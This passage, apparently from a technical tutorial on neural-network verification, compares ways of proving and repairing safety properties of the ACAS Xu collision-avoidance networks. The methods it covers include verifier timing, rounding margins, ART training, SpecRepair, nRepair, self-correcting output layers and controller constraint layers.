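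### Why five inputs make the ACAS Xu boxes tractable

An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units, which gives 2<sup>300</sup> combinations of active and inactive units, but most of these cannot occur. Each unit in the first hidden layer switches state along a flat boundary in the five-dimensional input space. Fifty such boundaries divide this space into at most about 2.4 million pieces, whereas 50 units have 2<sup>50</sup>, or about 10<sup>15</sup>, combinations of states. Later layers divide the pieces further, but the small number of inputs still limits how many combinations can occur.

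Because the network has only five inputs, it is also practical to split the input box into smaller boxes. Halving the range of every input gives only 32 boxes. For property 2, only the two angles need splitting. Dividing each angle's range into 100 parts gives 10,000 boxes, and a verifier can compute bounds for many of them in parallel.

Even so, Reluplex took a long time in 2017. The table shows the total times and numbers of splits that Katz and colleagues report, divided by the number of networks. It excludes cases that timed out.

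| Property | Result | Networks | Average time | Average number of splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proved | 41 | 2.7 hours | 37,131 |
| 2 | Violated | 35 | 39 minutes | 8,129 |
| 2 | Proved | 1 | 8 minutes | 88,388 |
| 3 | Proved | 42 | 11 minutes | 1,240 |
| 4 | Proved | 42 | 5 minutes | 570 |
| 5 | Proved | 1 | 5.4 hours | 58,914 |
| 6 | Proved | 1 | 50 hours | 548,496 |
| 8 | Violated | 1 | 11 hours | 116,697 |
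| 9 | Proved | 1 | 28 hours | 227,002 |
| 10 | Proved | 1 | 5.5 hours | 88,520 |

These 166 cases took a little over ten days in total. The 2025 competition set 186 cases, because it tested properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, and allowed 116 seconds for each case. Even a verifier that used all of that time would finish in six hours, and PyRAT decided all but one of the cases. Part of the improvement comes from hardware, so the comparison does not isolate progress in algorithms. Kaulen and colleagues report that the entrants chose machines with 32 or 64 virtual processors, some with a graphics card.

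For networks and regions of this size, verification is now fast enough to run after every training attempt, but this is not generally true for larger input regions or networks. Marabou timed out on many of the digit images, even though those networks were also small.

### Reporting the result for one region

For property 2, a verifier returns one answer per network, which is that the property holds, that it fails, or that time ran out. A percentage over test points would be meaningless because every point shares the same region. The fraction of networks proved to satisfy the property, such as 30 of 36, is meaningful but coarse, because a network that violates the property in a billionth of the region counts the same as N<sub>2,7</sub>, which violates it in at least 2.35%.

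The share of the region's volume with a proof is more informative. An engineer can calculate it as follows:

1. Cut the box into smaller boxes that together cover it without gaps.
2. Run the verifier on each one and add up the volumes of those with a proof.
3. Cut the boxes that contain a counterexample or ran out of time into smaller pieces, and repeat.
4. In boxes that still contain counterexamples, ask the verifier to prove the negation of the postcondition. A proof means that the whole box violates the property.

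Verification might prove that 98.6% of the region is safe and 0.3% violates the property, leaving 1.1% undecided. The violating share then lies between 0.3% and 1.4%. Any violation makes the property false, and proving that it holds requires proving 100% of the region safe.

The share of the box's volume where the network violates the property is not the probability of a violation in flight, because real encounters are not spread evenly over the box. The share also depends on the choice of variables. Converting feet to metres doesn't change it, but using the logarithm of distance would.

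Starting the verifier separately for each box can take longer than the verification. In the 2025 competition, the tools took between 0.9 and 14.2 seconds to start. At six seconds per start, startup alone would take almost 17 hours for 10,000 boxes, so the program should handle them all in one run.

The number of timeouts should be reported separately, along with the time limit. The 2024 comparison by Flinkow and colleagues reports that *DL2* had 20.51% verified satisfaction at the training radius. That is 73 of the 356 images that Marabou decided, or 14.6% of all 500 images. Excluding timeouts gives a representative rate only if the undecided images resemble the decided ones, but the difficult images are probably those where the output comes close to violating the postcondition.

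The network's accuracy should be reported with any of these figures. In the same comparison, one rule for photographs required that if the probability of "cat" is at least 0.1, then "dog" must be at least as probable as "frog", with similar rules for the other classes. Training with Łukasiewicz logic raised constraint security from 36.96% to 97.07%, but accuracy fell from 62.83% to 18.66%. The network had learned to keep the probability of "cat" low even for photographs of cats, so that the rule did not apply. A precondition on the input alone prevents this shortcut, because the network's outputs cannot affect whether the precondition holds.

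### Rounding errors

A proof normally describes the network in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Rounding can affect both the verifier's calculation and the network's output.

A verifier can avoid rounding errors by computing with exact fractions, but Katz and colleagues note that this is usually at least ten times slower. Reluplex instead measured its accumulated error after every 5,000 steps of a certain kind and rebuilt its equations from the original ones if the error exceeded one millionth. Most experiments needed two rebuilds or fewer. This safeguard does not guarantee a correct answer, as Reluplex's disputed results on property 2 illustrate. PyRAT's developers state that it accounts for rounding so that its bounds remain valid.

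Rounding in the network's own calculations depends on the computer. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the main part of the 2025 competition twice, first accepting only counterexamples that violated the property when recomputed, and then allowing a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, the number of answers counted as incorrect rose from 2 to 20 for CORA, from 0 to 19 for NNV, from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT and from 0 to 2 for PyRAT. Many of these disagreements probably concern outputs very close to the boundary of the postcondition, where each tool could be right about the calculation it performed.

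A small margin protects against rounding errors. For property 2, the engineer can use the verifier to prove that some turn scores at least 0.0001 higher than "clear of conflict". Rounding on the aircraft's computer would then have to change the difference by at least that much to cause a violation. The engineer still needs evidence that the rounding error is smaller, for example from comparing outputs on the aircraft's hardware with high-precision calculations.

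Verifiers can also contain programming errors. One benchmark in the competition contains hidden counterexamples that PGD has difficulty finding, so a verifier that claims a proof there probably has a bug. Another encodes logical puzzles with known answers. Developers can test their verifier on such cases and confirm important proofs with a second one. Kaulen and colleagues say a longer-term goal for the competition is to have verifiers produce proofs that another program can check.

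### Conditions that a verifier cannot accept

The competition's file format, VNN-LIB, accepts "or" and "and" in both the precondition and the postcondition, so it can express a union of boxes. It does not support trigonometric functions, so one power-grid benchmark builds the sines and cosines it needs into the network itself.

The same method works for a precondition that no box can express, such as "the intruder is within a circle of radius r" (x² + y² ≤ r²). One can use the smallest box around the circle as the input region, add a layer that outputs x² + y², and verify the postcondition "x² + y² > r², or Q". Inputs in the box but outside the circle satisfy this postcondition automatically. The verifier must be able to bound squares, which a verifier designed only for ReLU networks cannot do.

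Some preconditions describe what an image shows, such as "a vehicle is ten metres ahead", and no set of limits on individual pixels can express them. One competition benchmark feeds the output of an image generator into the network under test. The generator takes the distance to the vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings, so the precondition becomes a range for each of these five inputs. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and the engineer must separately establish that these resemble real camera images.

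In their 2024 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues also had to replace two postconditions. One limited the difference between the outputs at a data point and at a nearby input, which their tools could not handle because it involves two runs of the network. This is a limitation of the tools rather than of verification in general, because the output at a fixed data point is a constant. One can calculate it beforehand and write the requirement as ordinary upper and lower limits.

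The other postcondition required the correct class to have at least a certain probability. Marabou did not support softmax, which converts scores to probabilities, so Flinkow and colleagues instead set a minimum score for the correct class. That condition is weak because a network can satisfy it by giving every class a high score. A better replacement requires the correct class's score to exceed every other score by a fixed amount. With ten classes, a lead of 2.28 over each of the others guarantees a probability of at least 52%. This is stricter than necessary, but it uses only linear comparisons.

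## Removing the violations that remain

A counterexample from a verifier shows that a trained network violates the property at one input, but not how to change the network so that the property holds throughout the region. Engineers can train on bounds that cover the whole region, retrain on the counterexamples, or leave the network unchanged and correct its output while it runs.

### Training on a proven bound

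Training on the worst input that a search finds can leave violations that the search misses. A verifier can compute an upper bound on the property loss over the whole region. The bound depends on the weights through sums, products and maxima, so it has usable gradients and training can lower it. If the bound reaches zero, the property holds for every input in the region.

The problem is that the limit may be far too high. Consider the network

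y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

on the region [0, 1], with the requirement y ≤ 0.6. The output rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and stays there, so the network satisfies the requirement. Interval bounds cannot prove this. The first unit returns at most 1 and the second at least 0, which gives y ≤ 1. No single input produces both values, because the first unit returns 1 only at x = 1, where the second returns 0.5.

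Cutting the region into pieces tightens the bound. On a piece [l, u] in the left half, the second unit returns 0, so the bound is u, which is at most 0.5. In the right half, the first unit returns at most u and the second at least l − 0.5, so

y ≤ u − (l − 0.5) = 0.5 + (u − l)

The bound is therefore 0.5 plus the width of the piece. It is 1 for the whole right half, and repeated halving lowers it to 0.75, 0.625 and then 0.5625, for pieces of width 0.0625. Computing bounds for eight such pieces and for the left half as a single piece proves the property.

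Splitting also protects accuracy. Suppose training can change the weights a and b in y = a · ReLU(x) − b · ReLU(x − 0.5), which both start at 1. Over the unsplit region the bound is a, so training lowers a to 0.6. The output at x = 1 then falls from 0.5 to 0.1, even though the network satisfied the property from the start. With the nine pieces, every bound is already below 0.6, so training leaves the weights unchanged.

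### Abstraction refinement-guided training

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *ART*, build a training method on this idea. The name stands for abstraction refinement-guided training. Each round works as follows:

1. For every piece of the region, compute bounds on the outputs and the highest property loss that these bounds allow.
2. Add up the losses of all pieces and the prediction loss on the data. If the property loss is zero and the prediction loss is low enough, stop.
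3. Otherwise, take one gradient step on the weights.
4. Select the pieces with the highest property loss, up to 200 in the experiments, and cut each of them in half.

ART chooses which input to cut a piece along by multiplying the piece's width in each input by the gradient of the loss with respect to that input. It picks the input with the largest product, because that cut is likely to lower the loss most. A demonstration network with two inputs and two hidden units reached a property loss of zero after 11 rounds, with 76 pieces.

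The demonstration used interval bounds, but the main experiments used DeepPoly, which computes linear bounds like those described earlier. In the example with two ReLU units, a lower bound of slope 1 on the second unit gives y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5 without any splitting. But linear bounds are looser in the much larger ACAS Xu networks, so splitting is useful again.

ART guarantees that the network satisfies the property if the property loss reaches zero, at least in exact arithmetic, but training may not reduce the loss to zero.

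Lin and colleagues tested ART on all 45 ACAS Xu networks, which they divide into 36 unsafe and nine safe networks. They drew 10,000 training inputs and 5,000 test inputs uniformly from the input space and labelled them with the original networks, so accuracy means agreement with the original network. The version of ART with splitting cut the input regions into as many as 5,000 pieces before changing any weights.

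| Networks | Splitting | Proved safe | Lowest accuracy | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 unsafe | Yes | 100% | 90.38% | 96.10% |
| | No | 94.44% | 87.88% | 94.45% |
| 9 safe | Yes | 100% | 93.82% | 96.25% |
| | No | 88.89% | 86.32% | 94.29% |

Every network ended with a proof, after an average of 69 seconds of training on one graphics card. Training without splitting took 58 seconds and left about three networks without a proof.

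*Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* reports that ART produced 45 safe networks, with accuracies of 94.4% and 94.3%. These accuracies match the runs without splitting, which did not make all the networks safe. The runs that made all the networks safe reached about 96%.

The accuracy drop of about four percentage points occurs mostly outside property 2's region. Only about one of the 5,000 test inputs lies inside it, so disagreement there could barely affect the mean. Some of the drop may come from retraining on 10,000 sampled inputs. Measuring that share would require a run with the same data but no property loss, which the published results do not include. Loose bounds are another likely cause. The nine networks that were safe from the start lost almost as much accuracy as the others, just as the small example lost accuracy when training lowered a loose bound.

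ART did not always prove every property. Lin and colleagues also used it to train a network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide, with 500 robustness properties around individual data points. Training stalled with 481 properties proved and an accuracy of 96.83%. An earlier network for the same task satisfied 328 properties with an accuracy of 99.87%. Splitting mattered more here than for ACAS Xu. Without it, ART proved 420 properties and accuracy fell to 86.3%.

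*Trainify* applies a related idea to controllers that learn by trial and error. It trains the controller on a finite set of coarse, abstract states, verifies it during training and uses counterexamples to refine the states. Both methods divide the space of inputs or states, so they suit controllers with few inputs better than networks that process images.

### Retraining on counterexamples

Repair starts from a trained network that violates the property and changes its weights until it no longer does. SpecRepair, the tool of Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, works as follows:

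1. Search the region for the input that violates the property most.
2. Continue training on the original data, with a penalty for each counterexample.
3. If a counterexample still violates the property, double the weight of its penalty and train again.
4. Once all the known counterexamples satisfy the property, repeat the search, and return to step 2 if it finds a new one.
5. When the search finds nothing, call a verifier. A proof ends the repair, and a new counterexample restarts it at step 2.

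The search is SpecAttack, described earlier. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues report that SpecRepair typically calls the verifier only once.

The penalty is μ · max(0, violation), where μ starts at 1. Suppose that the prediction loss is θ² for a single weight θ, and that a counterexample requires θ ≥ 1. Training then minimises

θ² + μ · max(0, 1 − θ)

With μ = 1, the minimum is at θ = 0.5, which violates the requirement. Doubling μ to 2 moves the minimum to θ = 1, which satisfies the requirement exactly. A squared penalty, μ · (1 − θ)² for θ below 1, would put the minimum at θ = μ/(1 + μ), which stays below 1 however large μ becomes.

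Bauer-Marquart and colleagues compared four tools on 36 ACAS Xu cases, with a limit of three hours per case. Property 2 accounts for 33 of the cases. The other three are property 7 on N<sub>1,9</sub>, property 8 on N<sub>2,9</sub>, and five properties together on N<sub>2,9</sub>. The table's medians for accuracy and score error cover only each tool's successful repairs, and accuracy again means agreement with the original network.

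| Tool | Repaired | Median accuracy | Median score error | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair | 28 | 99.5% | 0.1 | 9.6 minutes |
| nRepair | 29 | 87.6% | 1,996 | 10 seconds |
| *DL2* | 3 | 93.4% | 6.0 | 3 hours |
| Minimal modification | 0 | – | – | 3 hours |

All the successful repairs were for property 2, and no tool repaired any of the other three cases. ART's result is stronger in this respect, because its 45 safe networks include N<sub>1,9</sub> and N<sub>2,9</sub>. But SpecRepair stayed much closer to the original networks. It changes the weights only when it finds an actual violation, whereas ART also changes them when a bound is too loose.

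*DL2* trains with a property loss but does not call a verifier, and 33 of its 36 networks still violated their properties. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues attribute this to the program's built-in prediction loss and to its having no stopping rule except a large number of iterations. Multiplying losses for "or" may also have contributed, because this barely corrects a violation when the scores are nearly tied. On small photographs, however, *DL2* repaired all 100 robustness cases and SpecRepair repaired 88, though *DL2*'s median accuracy was 61.8%, compared with 69.6% for SpecRepair. On handwritten digits, *DL2* repaired ten of 100 cases and SpecRepair repaired all of them.

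Minimal modification, a method by Goldberger and colleagues, uses a verifier to compute the smallest weight change that makes the network satisfy the property. It timed out in every ACAS Xu case.

Lin and colleagues had less success with counterexamples. They retrained eight networks, which together cover all ten properties, on counterexamples from the verifier ReluVal and stopped after 20 epochs because they saw no further improvement. Most of the networks still violated a property, and some lost much of their accuracy. Training on 5,000 random points from the precondition regions also failed in most cases. Some of the ten properties are harder than property 2, which may explain part of the difference from SpecRepair's results. SpecRepair also raises the penalty until each counterexample is gone, a step Lin and colleagues do not mention.

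### Whether the repair loop ends

Each repair can create a new violation elsewhere, so the loop might never end. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* examines this possibility by treating repair as the problem of minimising the prediction loss while satisfying the postcondition at every input in the region. This problem has infinitely many constraints, one for each input. The loop enforces only finitely many of them, one for each counterexample found so far.

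If the loop ends, the result also solves the original problem. The verifier has shown that the network satisfies all the constraints, and no network that does so can have a lower loss than the best network for a shorter list of them. This assumes that training finds a global minimum each time. If it finds only a local minimum, the result is also a local minimum of the full problem.

Whether the loop ends depends on the model, the region and the verifier:

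| Model and region | Counterexample returned | Does the loop end? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, bounded region with flat sides | The worst | Yes |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid unit, box | The worst | Yes |
| Neural network, bounded region | The worst | Unknown |
| Neural network, unbounded region | The worst | Not always |
| Any model | Any | Not always |

For a linear model, the worst violation is always at one of the box's finitely many corners, so the list of counterexamples cannot grow forever. The same argument works for a single ReLU or sigmoid unit, provided the verifier chooses a corner when several inputs are equally bad. A larger network can have its worst violation anywhere in the box, and the location can move after every repair, so it is unresolved whether the list eventually stops growing. This is the case for the ACAS Xu properties.

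The last row holds even for the simple model f(x) = θ − x on [0, 1], with the requirement f(x) ≥ 0 and a preference for θ close to 0. Training should accept only θ = 1. If the verifier returns the worst counterexample, x = 1, one repair sets θ to 1. If it returns any counterexample, it might give 1/6, then 1/4, 3/10, 1/3, and so on towards 1/2. Each repair sets θ to the latest counterexample, so θ stays below 1/2 and the loop never ends.

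Requiring a small margin at each counterexample removes the problem in this example. If every repair must achieve θ − x ≥ 0.01, each new counterexample lies more than 0.01 above all the earlier ones, so the interval has room for at most 100. A similar argument applies to a neural network if its output margin never changes by more than K per unit of input. Repairing a counterexample to a margin of δ makes all inputs within δ/K of it safe, and they remain safe in later rounds because the counterexample stays on the list. Each new counterexample must therefore be more than δ/K from all the earlier ones, and a bounded region has room for only finitely many such points.

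This argument does not settle the open case, because ordinary training does not limit K and might not find weights that satisfy the whole list. The number of rounds could also be enormous. In a five-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a δ/K of 0.01 allows about ten billion counterexamples.

In practice, the loop usually ends much sooner. In the property 2 repairs described earlier, it ended for all 34 networks even when the verifier stopped at the first counterexample, despite the theoretical risk of stopping there. Using the worst counterexamples usually reduced the number of rounds, but finding them took more time than it saved. These repairs used SpecRepair's penalties with a margin of 0.0001.

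### Patching only the pieces that fail

SpecRepair changes a single set of weights used for all inputs, so a repair can alter the output anywhere. Dong and colleagues' tool nRepair confines each change to a small part of the precondition region. It tries to verify the property, cuts the region in half if the proof fails, and continues until it has separated the pieces where the property is proved from those where it is not.

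In each remaining piece, nRepair takes a counterexample and computes which unit's output most influences the violation. It shifts that output in the direction that reduces the violation and replaces it with a constant. It then reruns the verifier on the piece and repeats the procedure if necessary. The deployed system contains the original network, one patched copy for each repaired piece, and gates that send every input to the right copy.

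Dong and colleagues report success in 98.46% of their ACAS Xu repair tasks, taking an average of 6.5 minutes per network. Across all their networks, including image classifiers, the repaired versions matched the originals on 97.51% of test inputs.

In their comparison, Bauer-Marquart and colleagues report a median accuracy of 87.6%, which seems too low if the gates were used. Almost all uniformly drawn inputs lie outside property 2's region, so the gates should send them to the unchanged original network, and agreement with it should exceed 99.9%. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues may have run the patched copies on all inputs, without the gates. If so, their figures for accuracy and score error describe the copies, not the complete repaired system.

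The gates also make the output jump at the edge of each piece. A jump between two permitted advisories may be acceptable for ACAS Xu, but a controller that sets a continuous quantity, such as acceleration, could change it abruptly.

### Correcting the output while the network runs

Once a system has gates that react to the input, it can also enforce the property directly. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* adds a layer after the network that processes every output as follows:

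1. Check which preconditions the current input satisfies, and collect their postconditions.
2. If the output satisfies all of them, pass it on unchanged.
3. Otherwise, look for an order of the scores that satisfies them, starting with orders that keep the network's preferred class.
4. Rearrange the existing scores into that order.
5. If no order satisfies all the postconditions, return no answer.

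The layer accepts postconditions made of comparisons between scores, joined by "and" and "or". Nine of the ten ACAS Xu properties have this form. The exception is property 1, which limits the clear-of-conflict score to 1,500. An engineer could enforce that limit separately by replacing any higher score with 1,500.

In the earlier example of an output that violates property 2, swapping the scores for "clear of conflict" (COC) and weak left is enough:

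| Score | COC | Weak left | Weak right | Strong left | Strong right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| After | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The advisory remains "strong right", which has the lowest score. The layer does not always find the smallest change, because it uses the first suitable order. In the paper's example of property 2, it moves three scores where swapping two would have been enough.

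The safety guarantee holds for every input and any weights, as long as the postconditions that apply do not contradict each other. It covers the outputs as computed, so rounding inside the network cannot break it. The layer keeps the network's preferred class whenever the property permits it. So if the property always permits the correct answer, the layer never turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

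With this layer, each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks satisfies whichever of the nine properties apply to it. The corrected networks also agree with the originals on all 5,000 test inputs, but this is limited evidence because the original networks supplied the labels and hardly any test inputs lie in regions such as that of property 2. Correcting a violation of property 2 also never changes the advisory, because the network chooses the advisory with the lowest score and the violation concerns the one with the highest. Correcting a violation of property 8 always changes the advisory, since that property requires COC or weak left to have the lowest score, but no test input produced such a violation.

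The layer takes 0.26 milliseconds per input on a desktop graphics card. The ACAS Xu networks are so small that this makes a prediction up to eight times as slow. The time depends on the number of classes and the constraints, but hardly on the size of the network. For an image classifier with 24 million parameters and 100 classes, the layer took 0.82 milliseconds. That classifier had to rank five classes from one group, such as five kinds of the same animal, above all others. The original network violated this rule on about 98% of inputs, and the layer removed every violation without lowering accuracy.

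### Constraint layers for controllers

Reordering does not help a controller whose output is a physical quantity, but a layer can enforce a numerical limit instead. For the vehicle that must stop at x = 1, the exact safety envelope is u ≤ 10(1 − x), so the last layer can output

u = min(f(x), 10(1 − x))

The vehicle then obeys the envelope whatever the network returns. The layer needs no boxes to approximate the sloping limit, and its output is continuous, because the minimum of two continuous functions is continuous. The same method works for the vancomycin controller, where c is the current concentration and K the peak that one unit of drug causes:

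dose = min(max(f(c), 0), (C<sub>safe</sub> − c)/K)

For every c from 0 to C<sub>safe</sub>, this dose is nonnegative and stays within the cap, including at c = C<sub>safe</sub>, where the verified specification needed an exception. The proof no longer requires a verifier, but it still requires K to be correct for the patient.

If several linear limits apply to several outputs at once, the layer can project the output onto the permitted set by solving a quadratic program, as described earlier for inputs. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* mentions that Donti and colleagues used such optimisation layers to enforce the stability of controllers. Solving a quadratic program for every output is slower than taking a minimum, which matters if the controller has to respond quickly.

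No layer can prevent a violation once every available action is unsafe, as when the vehicle with momentum brakes too late. The engineer still has to derive an envelope that excludes such states.

### Whether enforcement makes training unnecessary

The table compares the three main methods on ACAS Xu. The experiments used different computers and test inputs, so small differences mean little.

| | ART | SpecRepair | Self-correcting layer |
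|---|---|---|---|
| Property 2 satisfied | All 36 networks it applies to | 28 of 33 | All 36 networks it applies to |
| Properties 7 and 8 satisfied | Yes | No | Yes |
| Property 1 covered | Yes | Not tested alone | No |
| Agreement with the original | 96% (mean) | 99.5% (median) | 100% |
| Preparation per network | 69 seconds | 9.6 minutes | None |
| Extra time per input | None | None | 0.26 milliseconds |

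If the only aim is to guarantee a property of this form, enforcement makes training for the property unnecessary. The layer also works with preconditions that are hard to use in training. For example, "the ownship is at least 1,085 feet per second faster than the intruder" does not describe a box, but a program can check it with one subtraction.

Training still affects which permitted output the system gives. If a network violates property 8 by advising a strong left turn, the layer selects either COC or weak left using only the scores of the network that just made the mistake. Retraining on labels from the lookup table could teach the network which of the two is right. The developers of ACAS Xu planned to retrain after seeing the counterexample to property 8, which shows that they wanted the correct advisory and not just a permitted one.

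How much this matters depends on how often the layer corrects an output. For N<sub>2,7</sub>, at least 2.35% of property 2's region violates the property, which is about one in 215,000 inputs drawn uniformly from the whole space. Corrections that rare hardly affect average performance. Under the image classifier's rule, by contrast, the layer corrects nearly every output.

Training with the layer in place might reduce the number of corrections, but *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* reports that a simple attempt had no clear advantage over adding the layer afterwards. When a network is trained through a minimum, its output doesn't depend on the weights wherever the limit overrides it, so the gradient is zero and the network learns nothing from the data there. A property loss on f(x) before the minimum still has a gradient.

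Enforcement is also impossible in some systems. A program cannot check a precondition such as "a vehicle is ten metres ahead" from an image's pixels without another network, which may be wrong. Certified software may not allow an extra layer. Even where a layer can be added, one that switches on at the edge of a region can make the output jump. Retraining the network avoids this.

One use of the ACAS Xu scores defeats all three methods. Because its sensors are imperfect, the system can consider several possible states, average each advisory's scores over them and choose on the basis of the averages. Suppose that there are two equally likely states, and that all scores missing from the table are 0:

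| | COC | Weak left | Weak right |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 |
| State 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The network satisfies property 2 in both states, but "clear of conflict" (COC) has the highest average score. If the averaged ranking matters, either a layer after the averaging has to correct it, or the property has to require something that still holds after averaging, such as the same turn scoring higher than COC in every state.

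### Choosing a method

The following procedure starts with the steps that take the least work and change the network the least.

1. **Examine the counterexamples.** Run them through the lookup table, dosing rule or other source of the labels. If the source violates the property too, either the data or the property is wrong, and repairing the network would only hide the conflict. Domain experts may also judge the behaviour acceptable, as they did for property 2.
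2. **Check whether a layer is possible.** The running system must be able to evaluate the precondition and change the output in time. If it can, and the postcondition compares scores or limits a quantity, add the layer. Test it on inputs just inside and outside the region to see whether the output jumps.
3. **Count the corrections.** Run the system in simulation and record how often the layer acts and which outputs it substitutes. If it acts often or substitutes poor outputs, add labelled data from the region or train with a property loss, and keep the layer.
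4. **If a layer is impossible, try repair.** SpecRepair's results suggest that repair preserves accuracy best when the violations are limited to a small region. Use a fast search first, let the verifier stop at the first counterexample, require a small margin and set a time limit.
5. **If repair does not finish, train on bounds.** ART is the better choice when new counterexamples keep appearing or the verifier cannot decide. Start from the partly repaired weights and split the region before the first weight update, so that loose bounds do not change the network more than necessary.
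6. **If the bound does not reach zero, inspect the remaining pieces.** Search them for real violations. If there are none, the bound is probably too loose, and more splitting or a slower, more exact verifier may complete the proof. If violations remain in the same place after several attempts, compare the postcondition there with the labels and with any other properties that apply.
7. **Test the version that will be deployed.** Verify the final weights with a second verifier, or test the layer's code on known violations. Measure accuracy separately inside the region, on inputs drawn from it.
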